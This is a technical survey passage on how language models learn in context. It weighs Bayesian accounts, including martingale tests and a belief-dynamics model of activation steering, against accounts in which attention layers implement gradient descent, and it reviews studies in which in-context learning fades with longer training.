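Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that a Bayesian predictor must have whatever its prior. They considered exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as draws from an urn with replacement. For such data, a Bayesian predictor gives the next item and every later item the same probabilities:

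$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

This is the martingale property. With the two urns, the probability of red after one red ball is 0.68. Suppose the predictor now generates the next ball itself and updates on it. With probability 0.68 the generated ball is red and the prediction rises to about 0.765, and with probability 0.32 it is blue and the prediction falls to 0.5. The average is

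$$0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.68,$$

so the prediction has not moved on average. This is as it should be, because generated data contain no new information about the urn. If a model's predictions drift on average as it generates more data, they cannot come from Bayesian inference on exchangeable data.

Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations and had them continue it many times. They checked whether the continuations drifted and whether the values within each one were related as the property requires, comparing the results with the range produced by a Bayesian model. The data were zeros and ones, numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

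Given 50 observations of zeros and ones, most models stayed within the expected range when continuing the sequence for 25 items, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common in continuations of 100 items. On bell-curve data, Llama 2, Mistral and both sizes of GPT-3 clearly failed the main test, while GPT-3.5 passed. On the patient descriptions, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the Bayesian standard.

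Another test measured the model's uncertainty by the spread of its continuations. If the model is Bayesian, this uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as observations accumulate. The uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

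The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues make this point too, so they mostly used short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on bell-curve data are harder to dismiss because they occurred in continuations half as long as the observed series.

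*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) responds to this objection by examining how much the violations increase a model's loss. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 when the examples come in one order and 0.8 in another. The model violates exchangeability, but its average over both orders is correct. Using a single order adds only about 0.036 bits of loss per prediction on average, compared with a loss of 1 bit for predicting a fair coin toss.

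Chlon and colleagues measured this extra loss in two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights. After 256 zeros and ones, the smaller model's loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of the Bayesian predictions, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits higher. With four symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These results are for predictions blended with 1% of a uniform distribution, which prevents extreme errors. On a number-prediction task with one input variable, the smaller model's extra loss fell from 0.39 bits after 25 examples to 0.13 after 100.

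After 256 symbols, however, almost any sensible method gives similar predictions. Short sequences are a better test, and on these the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies. But observed frequencies are a weak baseline, since they give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Adding one to every count avoids this and gives exactly the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior, so a model could match it even on short sequences by simple counting.

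The two papers agree that these models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but disagree about whether a good approximation should be called Bayesian. The answer depends on how the model is used. For one prediction at a time, a small extra loss may not matter. Filling in missing patients in a clinical trial, the example Falck and colleagues give, requires predictions that do not drift.

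Neither result directly refutes Xie and colleagues' theory. The training documents in that theory are not exchangeable, because each hidden state depends on the one before. An exact Bayesian predictor for such documents could change its answer when the examples change order. Some of the order effects in GINC may therefore be correct inference, although the four-layer transformer was inaccurate enough that some are probably mistakes.

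### Whether a flexible prior can fit anything

If researchers can choose the prior after seeing a model's behaviour, the Bayesian account risks explaining every result. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti makes this worry precise for exchangeable data, because it shows that any predictor that treats the order as irrelevant is equivalent to Bayesian inference under some prior. Still, the martingale test shows that the claim that such a prior exists can be false. The test's result hardly depends on the prior once there are enough data. In one setting with 50 observations, Falck and colleagues replaced a uniform prior with a prior under which a one occurs only about 8% of the time, and the expected range changed by about 0.0001.

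For ordinary text, where order matters, the claim has much less content. Every language model assigns a probability to every sequence, and its next-token predictions are conditional probabilities derived from these. In this sense, even an untrained model updates correctly on its own assumptions. The Bayesian account is therefore testable only if the prior and the likelihoods are fixed independently, or if they take a simple form that must also predict new data.

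Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a simple form of the Bayesian account on large models. They asked a model whether it would say a given statement, in a prompt that included up to 128 earlier questions answered as a particular character would answer them. The five characters included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a behaviour. They computed this vector by subtracting the model's average internal state on contrasting answers from its average state on answers that suit the character.

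Their formula for the log odds that the model answers in character is

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $c$ is the character, $c'$ is any other behaviour, $b$ is the log prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $a$ sets how much the steering counts. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and the steering as a change to the prior.

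The formula predicts a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the model becomes more likely than not to answer in character after 16 examples, where $\sqrt{N}$ reaches 4. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, this happens after 9 examples.

For each model and character, the experimenters fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They then predicted the results for strengths left out of the fit. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.98 on average, and 0.97 for the turning points. Qwen and Gemma models gave similar results, as did a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which needed far fewer examples.

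A formula with four adjustable numbers cannot fit just any pattern in 725 averages, so its success is better evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the results. But most of the steering strengths left out of a fit lie between strengths used in it, which makes the results easier to predict. The prior is also fitted, although one could measure it directly from the model's answers without examples or steering. The formula also departs from the usual application of Bayes' rule to independent examples, which would give each example equal weight and so set $\alpha$ to 0. With $\alpha=0.5$, the sixteenth example adds only about an eighth as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues included this discount because earlier studies had found that language models gain less and less from additional examples.

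The steering results give evidence about the inside of the network. Steering at one layer shifted the log odds by about the same amount whatever the number of examples, as expected if the model represents its belief along the steering direction. But a network that only added up influences on its answer, without representing a prior or a likelihood, would behave the same way. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and very strong steering drove the answers towards chance. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts, so it does not show that the model updates correctly on any single prompt.

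Bigelow and colleagues also tested financial sentences whose sentiment labels they had systematically swapped. The 8-billion-weight Llama model learned the swapped labels from the prompt, though it needed many more examples than for the characters. The formula again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. Min and colleagues used 16 examples in most of their tests, which may be too few to override what a model has learned about ordinary labels.

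## In-context learning as gradient descent inside the forward pass

The Bayesian account describes the best prediction for a prompt, but not how a network could compute it. The gradient-descent account proposes that the layers of a transformer do this by fitting a small model to the examples in the prompt and then applying it to the query. This small model exists only in the vectors that pass through the network.

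Much of the evidence comes from a task that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) gave transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of one linear function, followed by a new input whose output the network must predict. The experimenters choose a random function for each sequence, so the network has to infer the function from the examples.

### One gradient step as one attention layer

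Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the query is 3. The function doubles its input, so the answer is 6. To find it by gradient descent, one can fit the model $y = wx$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$. A step of size $s$ changes the weight to

$$w - s\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

With $w=0$ and $s=0.1$, the errors on the two examples are −2 and −4, and the sum is $-2\times1 - 4\times2 = -10$. The first step raises the weight to 1 and the prediction to 3. The errors are now −1 and −2, so a second step raises the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further step halves the prediction's remaining distance to 6.

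A single attention layer can produce the same prediction, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They used linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division that make ordinary attention weights positive and sum to 1. If $w$ starts at zero, the weight after one step is $s\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

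$$s\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_q).$$

A linear attention head computes exactly this sum if its query is $x_q$, its keys are the inputs $x_i$ and its values are the outputs $y_i$. In the example, it gives $0.1 \times (2\times1\times3 + 4\times2\times3) = 3$. The head does these multiplications in a different order from gradient descent, so it never computes the weight 1.

To take a second step, the next layer needs to know how far the first one got. In the construction, each position holds an input and an output, and the layer subtracts from every output what the small model now predicts for it. Fitting these leftovers from zero has the same effect as continuing from the updated weight. The output slot at the query starts at 0 and collects the prediction with a minus sign, which a final multiplication by −1 removes:

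| Layers completed | Output slot, first example | Output slot, second example | Output slot, query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

When inputs and outputs are single numbers, the layer's weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

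The first matrix, used for keys and queries, keeps only the input. The second, used for values, keeps the output and reverses its sign. The third sets the step size.

Besides using a different form of attention from a language model, the construction lets examples attend to later examples and puts each input at the same position as its output. In text, an input and its answer are separate tokens, but another attention layer can merge them. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate inputs and outputs, its performance jumped to the level of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the jump, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring token, suggesting that this layer was joining inputs to outputs. They could train this network only with ordinary attention in the first layer.

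This division of labour resembles the one between an induction head and its previous-token head, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent. If every token's vector is at right angles to all the others, $x_i \cdot x_q$ is zero unless the two tokens match. The gradient step then returns the output that is paired with the matching token.

### What training finds

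The construction shows what a transformer can express, but training might find a different solution. To check this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on functions of 10 input numbers, with 10 examples in each prompt. They compared it with one step of gradient descent whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks.

The two made nearly identical predictions and responded almost identically to changes in the query. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and a network halfway between the two sets of weights had the same loss. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the test inputs were larger than those in training. In the example above, a step size of 0.2 would reach the right weight of 2 in one step, but for inputs 2 and 3 it would overshoot to 5.2. This shared failure is stronger evidence than the matching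 predictions, because many methods would agree with gradient descent on easy cases.

However, a single linear layer can only add up products of the examples and the query. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma later proved that one gradient step is the best predictor such a layer can implement for this kind of task. The earlier result therefore shows that training found the best solution available to the layer, but it is weaker evidence of what a network with more options would do.

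With more layers, networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, because the step must be small enough for the steepest direction. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described the deeper networks well. Besides taking a gradient step, it changes every input to

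$$x_j - \gamma\, XX^{\top} x_j,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs as columns and $\gamma$ is one extra number to tune. Suppose the curvature is 5 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\gamma=0.1$. The change multiplies the inputs by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.9 in the second, so the curvatures become $5\times0.5^2=1.25$ and $1\times0.9^2=0.81$. With the best fixed step size, a gradient step could leave up to 67% of the error before the change, but only about 21% after it.

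Methods that correct for curvature in this way are called preconditioned. GD++ matched the performance of a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, and the trained weights again agreed with the construction. For a network with five layers that had different weights, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, 10 numbers in all. The predictions of GD++ and the network then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. The evidence that deeper networks run this algorithm therefore comes more from their outputs than from their weights.

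Working at the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, considered a more direct method as well. Least squares finds the best weight without small steps. With one input number it is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i y_i x_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{10}{5} = 2$$

in the example. The denominator is the curvature of the loss. Second-order methods such as Newton's divide the gradient by the curvature, which is why they solve this problem in one step. With several input numbers, the division becomes the inversion of a matrix, and a standard formula (Sherman–Morrison) updates the inverse one example at a time. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of transformer layers can carry out one such update. For inputs of $d$ numbers, their construction needs vectors whose length grows with $d^2$, while a gradient step needs a length that grows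 only with $d$.

They then trained ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and multi-layer perceptrons, on functions of eight input numbers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods:

| Depth | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | one gradient step, but a poor fit |
| 2–4 layers | ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) |
| 8 or more layers | least squares |

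The predictions of a 16-layer network differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many functions fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions matched the one with the smallest weights, which is the conventional least-squares solution. When the outputs contained noise, the network's predictions were closest to those of the version of ridge regression that is Bayes-optimal for that amount of noise.

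The poor fit at one layer doesn't contradict von Oswald and colleagues' result, because their single layer received each input already joined to its output. The results for deep networks are harder to interpret. Gradient descent that starts from zero approaches the least-squares solution with the smallest weights after enough steps, so agreement with that solution cannot show whether a network took many efficient steps or solved the problem directly.

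Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read two quantities from a transformer's internal vectors: the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and the least-squares weights. In a task with four input numbers, the sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. Probes did much worse on networks trained with one fixed function, which have nothing to work out from the examples. The order fits an algorithm that first combines the examples and then solves for the weights. But gradient descent and least squares both use the sum, so finding it does not favour either. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

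Linear functions are a very limited class, but perceptrons can extend the method. Von Oswald and colleagues placed a perceptron before the attention layer and trained the network on sine waves with varying height and phase, using 10 points per wave. It behaved almost like a perceptron trained so that a single gradient step on its last layer would fit a new wave. The perceptron turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, and one step from zero then predicts

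$$s\sum_i y_i\, k(x_i, x_q), \qquad k(x_i,x_q)=m(x_i)\cdot m(x_q).$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction is a sum of the outputs in the prompt, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query. Statisticians have used such methods, known as kernel smoothing, since the 1960s without reference to gradient descent. The in-context predictor in Bryan Chan's model averages labels in a similar way. For a single layer, "gradient descent" and "similarity-weighted sum" describe the same calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that "similarity-weighted sum" is no longer an accurate description when several layers correct the errors that earlier ones left.

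### Softmax attention as a gradient step

Language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens, so results for linear attention and numerical outputs may not carry over to them. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied classification, which is closer to choosing a token. Each prompt contained 100 points on a sphere, divided evenly among five classes. For each prompt, the researchers placed five hidden class centres at random and gave every point the class of its nearest centre. A network with one single-head attention layer then had to classify a new point.

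All points have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_q$. Softmax attention weights an example by the exponential of its match with the query, and this therefore amounts to a Gaussian kernel, which falls off with distance:

$$e^{-\|x_i-x_q\|^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}.$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how near a point must be to count. One gradient step from zero with this kernel, on the usual classification loss, gives class scores of

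$$\eta \sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}},$$

where $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere. The denominator comes from the softmax. Dragutinović and colleagues treat it as part of a step size that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many examples lie near the query.

The exponential in softmax attention matters when a few examples match the query closely and many others match it moderately well. Suppose one example of class A coincides with the query, so its match is 1, and ten examples of class B each have a match of 0.5. Linear attention gives class A a score of 1 and class B a score of 5, so it predicts B. Softmax attention with $\sigma^2=0.1$ gives A about 94% of the weight. With $\sigma^2=1$, it gives A only about 14%, so softmax's advantage depends on learning a suitable width.

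The trained softmax layer closely matched this formula once the experimenters had tuned $\eta$ and $\sigma$, and a linear layer matched an ordinary gradient step. The experimenters then removed the two advantages of softmax one at a time. With the width fixed at $\sigma^2=1$, the adaptive step size helped little. A gradient step with a well-chosen width and a constant step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but had a higher loss because it was less confident. Some networks instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their classes.

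Part of the match is true by construction, because softmax attention over labels has the same formula. The experiment also showed that training reduced the layer's many weights to roughly two effective numbers. The adaptive step size stretches the usual meaning of gradient descent because it depends on the query. Normally, a model fitted to the examples would stay the same for every query.

### The claim about GPT models

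The experiments so far trained networks directly on prompts made of examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that in models trained on ordinary text, in-context learning is an implicit form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a finished model further by changing its weights.

Their argument also begins by dropping the softmax. The output of an attention head for a query vector $q$ then splits into a part that comes from the query text and a part that comes from the examples:

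$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^{\top}\Big)\,q.$$

Here $W_0$ stands for what the head would do without examples, and the $x_i$ are the vectors at the example tokens. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to the layer's weights, but the first factor of each product is then an error, the difference between what the layer produced and what it should have produced. In the attention head, the first factor is the value vector. Dai and colleagues call these value vectors "meta-gradients", but the algebra does not show that they measure errors in any task.

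They therefore also compared the two processes in practice. They used GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six text-classification data sets. The models either received up to 32 examples in the prompt or trained on the same examples, in the same order, for a single pass that changed only the key and value weights. Dai and colleagues reported three similarities:

- In-context learning got right 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected.
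- The two processes changed the outputs of attention layers in related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 and 0.23. Random changes scored about zero.
- The pattern of attention within the query was closer to that of a fine-tuned model than to that of the original (0.44 against 0.34 in the smaller model).

A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so 0.19 is a weak resemblance. The overlap in correct answers could also arise without any shared method. On SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly answered 92% of the items that fine-tuning had corrected, about the same as its 93% on all items, although the corrected items may be harder than average. Averaged over the six data sets, the smaller model's accuracy was 55% without examples, and it rose to 64% after fine-tuning but to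 76% with examples in the prompt.

### Untrained models and the order of examples

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found problems in the measurements. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the original output. As a result, part of the original vector remains after the subtraction and makes unrelated changes look alike. Deutch and colleagues show that two random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, get a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity for the real model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

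They also ran the comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn from context. These are the averages of their results over five data sets, with a stricter version of the attention measure that compares changes instead of raw patterns:

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, except for token embeddings and rescaling layers | 0.12 | 0.10 |
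| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the similarity in attention outputs, so this similarity cannot be evidence of an ability that training produced. The results for attention patterns weaken Dai and colleagues' argument less, because the trained model scored higher on average, although not on every data set.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that what happens at one layer in a forward pass depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers after it, because the gradient travels back from the final output. They designed a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own provisional prediction of the next token. This raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of changes in attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34, averaged over six data sets. The scores are still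 low, but the improvement suggests that if a language model does run some form of gradient descent, it is not the form that engineers use to train the whole model.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raise a further challenge in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, arguing that showing some transformer weights can imitate gradient descent is little evidence that models trained on natural text actually do so. The networks of von Oswald and Akyürek were trained only on lists of inputs and outputs, from the same type of task they were tested on.

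Shen and colleagues also compare the construction's weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. At that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, whereas far fewer of the model's actual weights are near zero. This argument is weak because only certain products of the matrices need to match, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, and many dense matrices have the same products. A better objection is that the construction's step size depends on the number of examples, so a language model would somehow have to adjust it for each prompt.

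Their main argument is that in-context learning cannot be equivalent to standard gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of the examples. A standard gradient step adds up the errors on all examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models often change their answers when the examples are reordered.

One reply is that gradient descent can also process examples one at a time, as in the construction of Akyürek and colleagues and the fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues, and that order then affects the result. For example, if the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, training on the pair (1, 2) and then (2, 5) gives a weight of 1.12, while the reverse order gives 1.10. Shen and colleagues tested this possibility with LLaMA-7B on AGNews, a set of news items sorted by topic, using eight examples in 10 different orders. The predictions varied considerably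 more across orders with in-context learning than with two one-at-a-time methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. This counts against a close match with those two methods, but not against every sequential algorithm. A transformer might also run a learning algorithm imperfectly, with errors that depend on order.

Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from four data sets and compared its 10 most likely next tokens with those of the original model given the same examples in its prompt. These two lists overlapped less than the lists the original model produced when given the examples in two different orders. However, models fine-tuned with different settings also often had little overlap with each other, so they were not a stable standard for comparison. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy was 36–49% with eight examples and 65–75% with 512,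 the latter comparable to in-context learning with a few examples. They take this as a sign that the examples in a prompt help the model recognise a task it has already learned.

The two replies make a strong case against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model itself. They are less decisive about whether the forward pass trains a small model inside it. Shen and colleagues tried to test that idea by fine-tuning only the value weights of one layer. But in von Oswald's construction, the value weights hold only the small model's starting point, and its progress appears in the vectors at each position. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search everywhere a small model might be.

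### An exact rewriting and what it explains

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed the approximations from the idea that a prompt acts like a change of weights. They consider an attention layer followed by a perceptron. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the query alone, $a_C$ its output when the examples are present, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the perceptron. Removing the examples and adding

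$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

to $W$ leaves the result unchanged, provided $a$ is not zero. With single numbers, let $a=2$, $a_C=3$ and $W=4$. With the examples, the perceptron receives 3 and computes $4\times3=12$. The formula gives $\Delta W = 4\times1\times2/4 = 2$, and without the examples the changed weight gives $6\times2=12$.

The proof keeps the softmax, and an extended version covers stacks of layers with a residual stream. In a 10-layer transformer, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. This agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence about how the network learned to use examples.

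Each token added to the prompt changes $\Delta W$, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as gradient descent on a series of losses. They concede that any sequence of additions can be written this way, because one can choose each loss so that its gradient equals the required change. The claim is informative only if someone could have specified the loss beforehand, as with the squared error on the examples. Dherin and colleagues show that the loss is this squared error when attention is linear and its weights are specially chosen, which recovers von Oswald's construction.

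For a network with softmax attention, they rely on an experiment that compares the implicit changes in a transformer trained on linear regression with real fine-tuning of its perceptron weights on the same examples. Both lowered the test error in a similar way, and the changes pointed in similar directions. The algebra does not guarantee this similarity, which makes the experiment more informative. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, because untrained models did well in the tests by Deutch and colleagues.

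The weight change also depends on the query, so the same prompt can correspond to different updated models for different queries. Dherin and colleagues approximated a single model for all queries by choosing the one weight change that best fits up to 100 of them. In a one-layer network trained on linear regression, the approximation worked better on new queries when it was fitted to more queries.

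The exact rewriting cannot by itself explain how in-context learning arose, because it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, and so applies equally to networks with and without the ability. It also holds for recurrent networks, although their implicit changes did not settle as the prompt grew, while those of attention layers shrank towards zero. Researchers could still use the rewriting to track the implicit changes through training and see when they begin to reduce the error on the task.

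The regression experiments come closer to explaining how in-context learning arises. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out that least squares also takes examples and a query and returns a prediction. An in-context learner differs in that its learning method can itself be learned by training on many prompts. In von Oswald's setting, every training sequence poses a new regression problem, so a layer lowers the loss by fitting the examples well, and a gradient step is the best fit a single linear layer can produce. Ordinary text rarely lists solved examples, so it gives a network no such direct reason to learn gradient descent.

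## In-context learning that appears and then fades with longer training

Unlike the regression problems, Stephanie Chan's character task lets a network succeed from memory as well as from the examples. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this task for up to 50 million steps, whereas the original experiments stopped at 500,000. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling.

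### A hundred times more training

The main network again had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 characters, but this time every training sequence was bursty. Accuracy on new pairings with the labels 0 and 1 first rose, as in the original experiments. It peaked later in training than those experiments had run, then gradually declined. Accuracy on the in-weights test, where the query's character is missing from the input, slowly increased. Two runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

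Stephanie Chan and colleagues had already seen some fading when part of the training data was non-bursty and so required the network to memorise labels. In the longer runs, the network could answer every training sequence from context, so it did not need to memorise labels.

The network had many chances to memorise the labels. At 32 sequences per step, 50 million steps make 1.6 billion sequences, and each character was the query about a million times. Exact sequences hardly ever repeated, because more than $10^{27}$ are possible, so the network memorised what they had in common, which was each character's label.

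The loss could keep falling after the network answered every training sequence correctly, because the loss also falls as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. These small improvements can favour one method over another long after accuracy reaches 100%.

A model can lose a useful ability while its loss is still falling, contrary to a common assumption about training. Memory and context give the same answers on these training data, so a network can switch from one to the other without its loss getting worse. Developers often train small models on far more text than is computationally efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Singh and colleagues warn that this practice, called overtraining, could make a model lose its in-context learning without the developers noticing.

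### What delays the fading

The experimenters varied the network and the data to see whether in-context learning would last:

| Change | Effect on the peak | Effect on the decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect | about equally steep |
| More drawings of each character, from 10 to 20 | higher | steeper |
| More characters, from 1,600 to 12,800 | higher | gentler |
| Longer vectors in the transformer | higher | gentler |
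| Zipf exponent of 1 | much later | gentle |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | in-context learning never appears | none to observe |

Adding characters helped in-context learning more than adding drawings of each character. With 256,000 labelled images in both cases, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 altered drawings of each. More characters and moderate skew both make many characters rarer, which probably slows memorisation, but they only postponed the decline.

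To test whether the effect depends on images, Singh and colleagues replaced the characters with token vectors from four LLaMA language models. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five and gave each class a label. In-context learning was harder to produce on these data and did not appear with some random seeds. Whenever it appeared, it faded, and sooner than with the images. Fading therefore does not depend on handwriting, but the networks were still trained on labelled lists rather than text.

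The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2.$$

With a moderate $\lambda$, in-context accuracy stopped declining within the length of the runs, and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that the network can read labels from the context with smaller weights than it needs to store them. With $\lambda$ above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and in-weights accuracy stayed poor.

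Penalising the multi-layer perceptrons or the image encoder reduced the fading, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Since perceptrons seem to hold much of what a network memorises, this result fits the idea that in-context learning fades because memorisation replaces it.

The effect of longer vectors also suggests that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the residual stream. In-context learning declines more gently in networks with longer vectors. This could be because longer vectors make in-context learning easier, or because they leave room for both methods. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters trained separate networks on data that only one method can solve. Longer vectors consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning, so weaker competition for space is the more likely explanation.

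### The strategy that remains

The 2023 experiments did not settle what replaces in-context learning. The networks answered every training sequence correctly but improved very slowly on the in-weights test. They did better when the correct label appeared somewhere in the input, next to the wrong character, which suggested that they still used part of the context.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed up the hint in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a smaller network with two attention layers of eight heads each and no perceptrons. They trained it on the enlarged set of 12,800 classes. Each sequence had only two labelled images and a query, and one of the two labelled images always belonged to the query's class.

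They tested saved copies of the network in four ways. In the examples below, the usual label of K is 31 and that of P is 7:

| Sequence | Labelled images | Query | Answer from in-context learning | Answer from the strategy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K 31, P 7 | K | 31 | 31 |
| In-context test | K 0, P 1 | K | 0 | a guess |
| In-weights test | P 7, R 940 | K | no correct label to copy | no correct label to copy |
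| Context-constrained test | P 31, R 940 | K | a guess | 31 |
| Flip test | K 7, P 31 | K | 7 | 31 |

The flip test shows which method dominates when a network has both. At first, in-context learning determined nearly all the answers. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both methods, and the balance shifted away from in-context learning. By the end, the network gave the old label in the flip test and performed at chance in the in-context test.

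The final network reached 98.7% accuracy on the context-constrained test, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%. On the in-weights test, its accuracy was only 0.08%, even after a training run 16 times as long. Chance on that test is 0.008%, so the network had learned almost no pure recall.

Singh and colleagues call the remaining strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The network chooses only among the labels that appear in the input, using the associations between images and labels stored in its weights. In-context learning in the narrow sense is gone, since the network does not use the input's pairing of images with labels.

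A strategy of this kind could also explain why the language models tested by Min and colleagues performed better with random labels than with unrelated words as labels. However, the similarity between those models and this one is only in behaviour, and nobody has shown that they used the same circuit.

### How the first layer changes

The second-layer heads perform the final step of both strategies by attending from the query to a label and copying that label to the output. When the experimenters forced a head to attend more to one label, the network's answer shifted toward that label almost in proportion.

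What changes is the information the first layer puts at each label's position. Early in training, some heads there attend from a label to the image before it, as the previous-token head of an induction circuit does. Later they attend from the label to itself. The flip test makes the consequence clear:

| First-layer heads attend to | The position of label 7 matches | The position of label 31 matches | Answer to the query K |
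|---|---|---|---|
| the previous token | K, the image before it | P, the image before it | 7 |
| the label itself | P, its usual character | K, its usual character | 31 |

The lower row depends on Singh and colleagues' hypothesis that the self-attending heads turn each label into a typical representation of its class, which the second layer can compare with the query. They could not confirm this directly, partly because the network seems to spread its 12,800 associations across all eight heads, with overlap between them.

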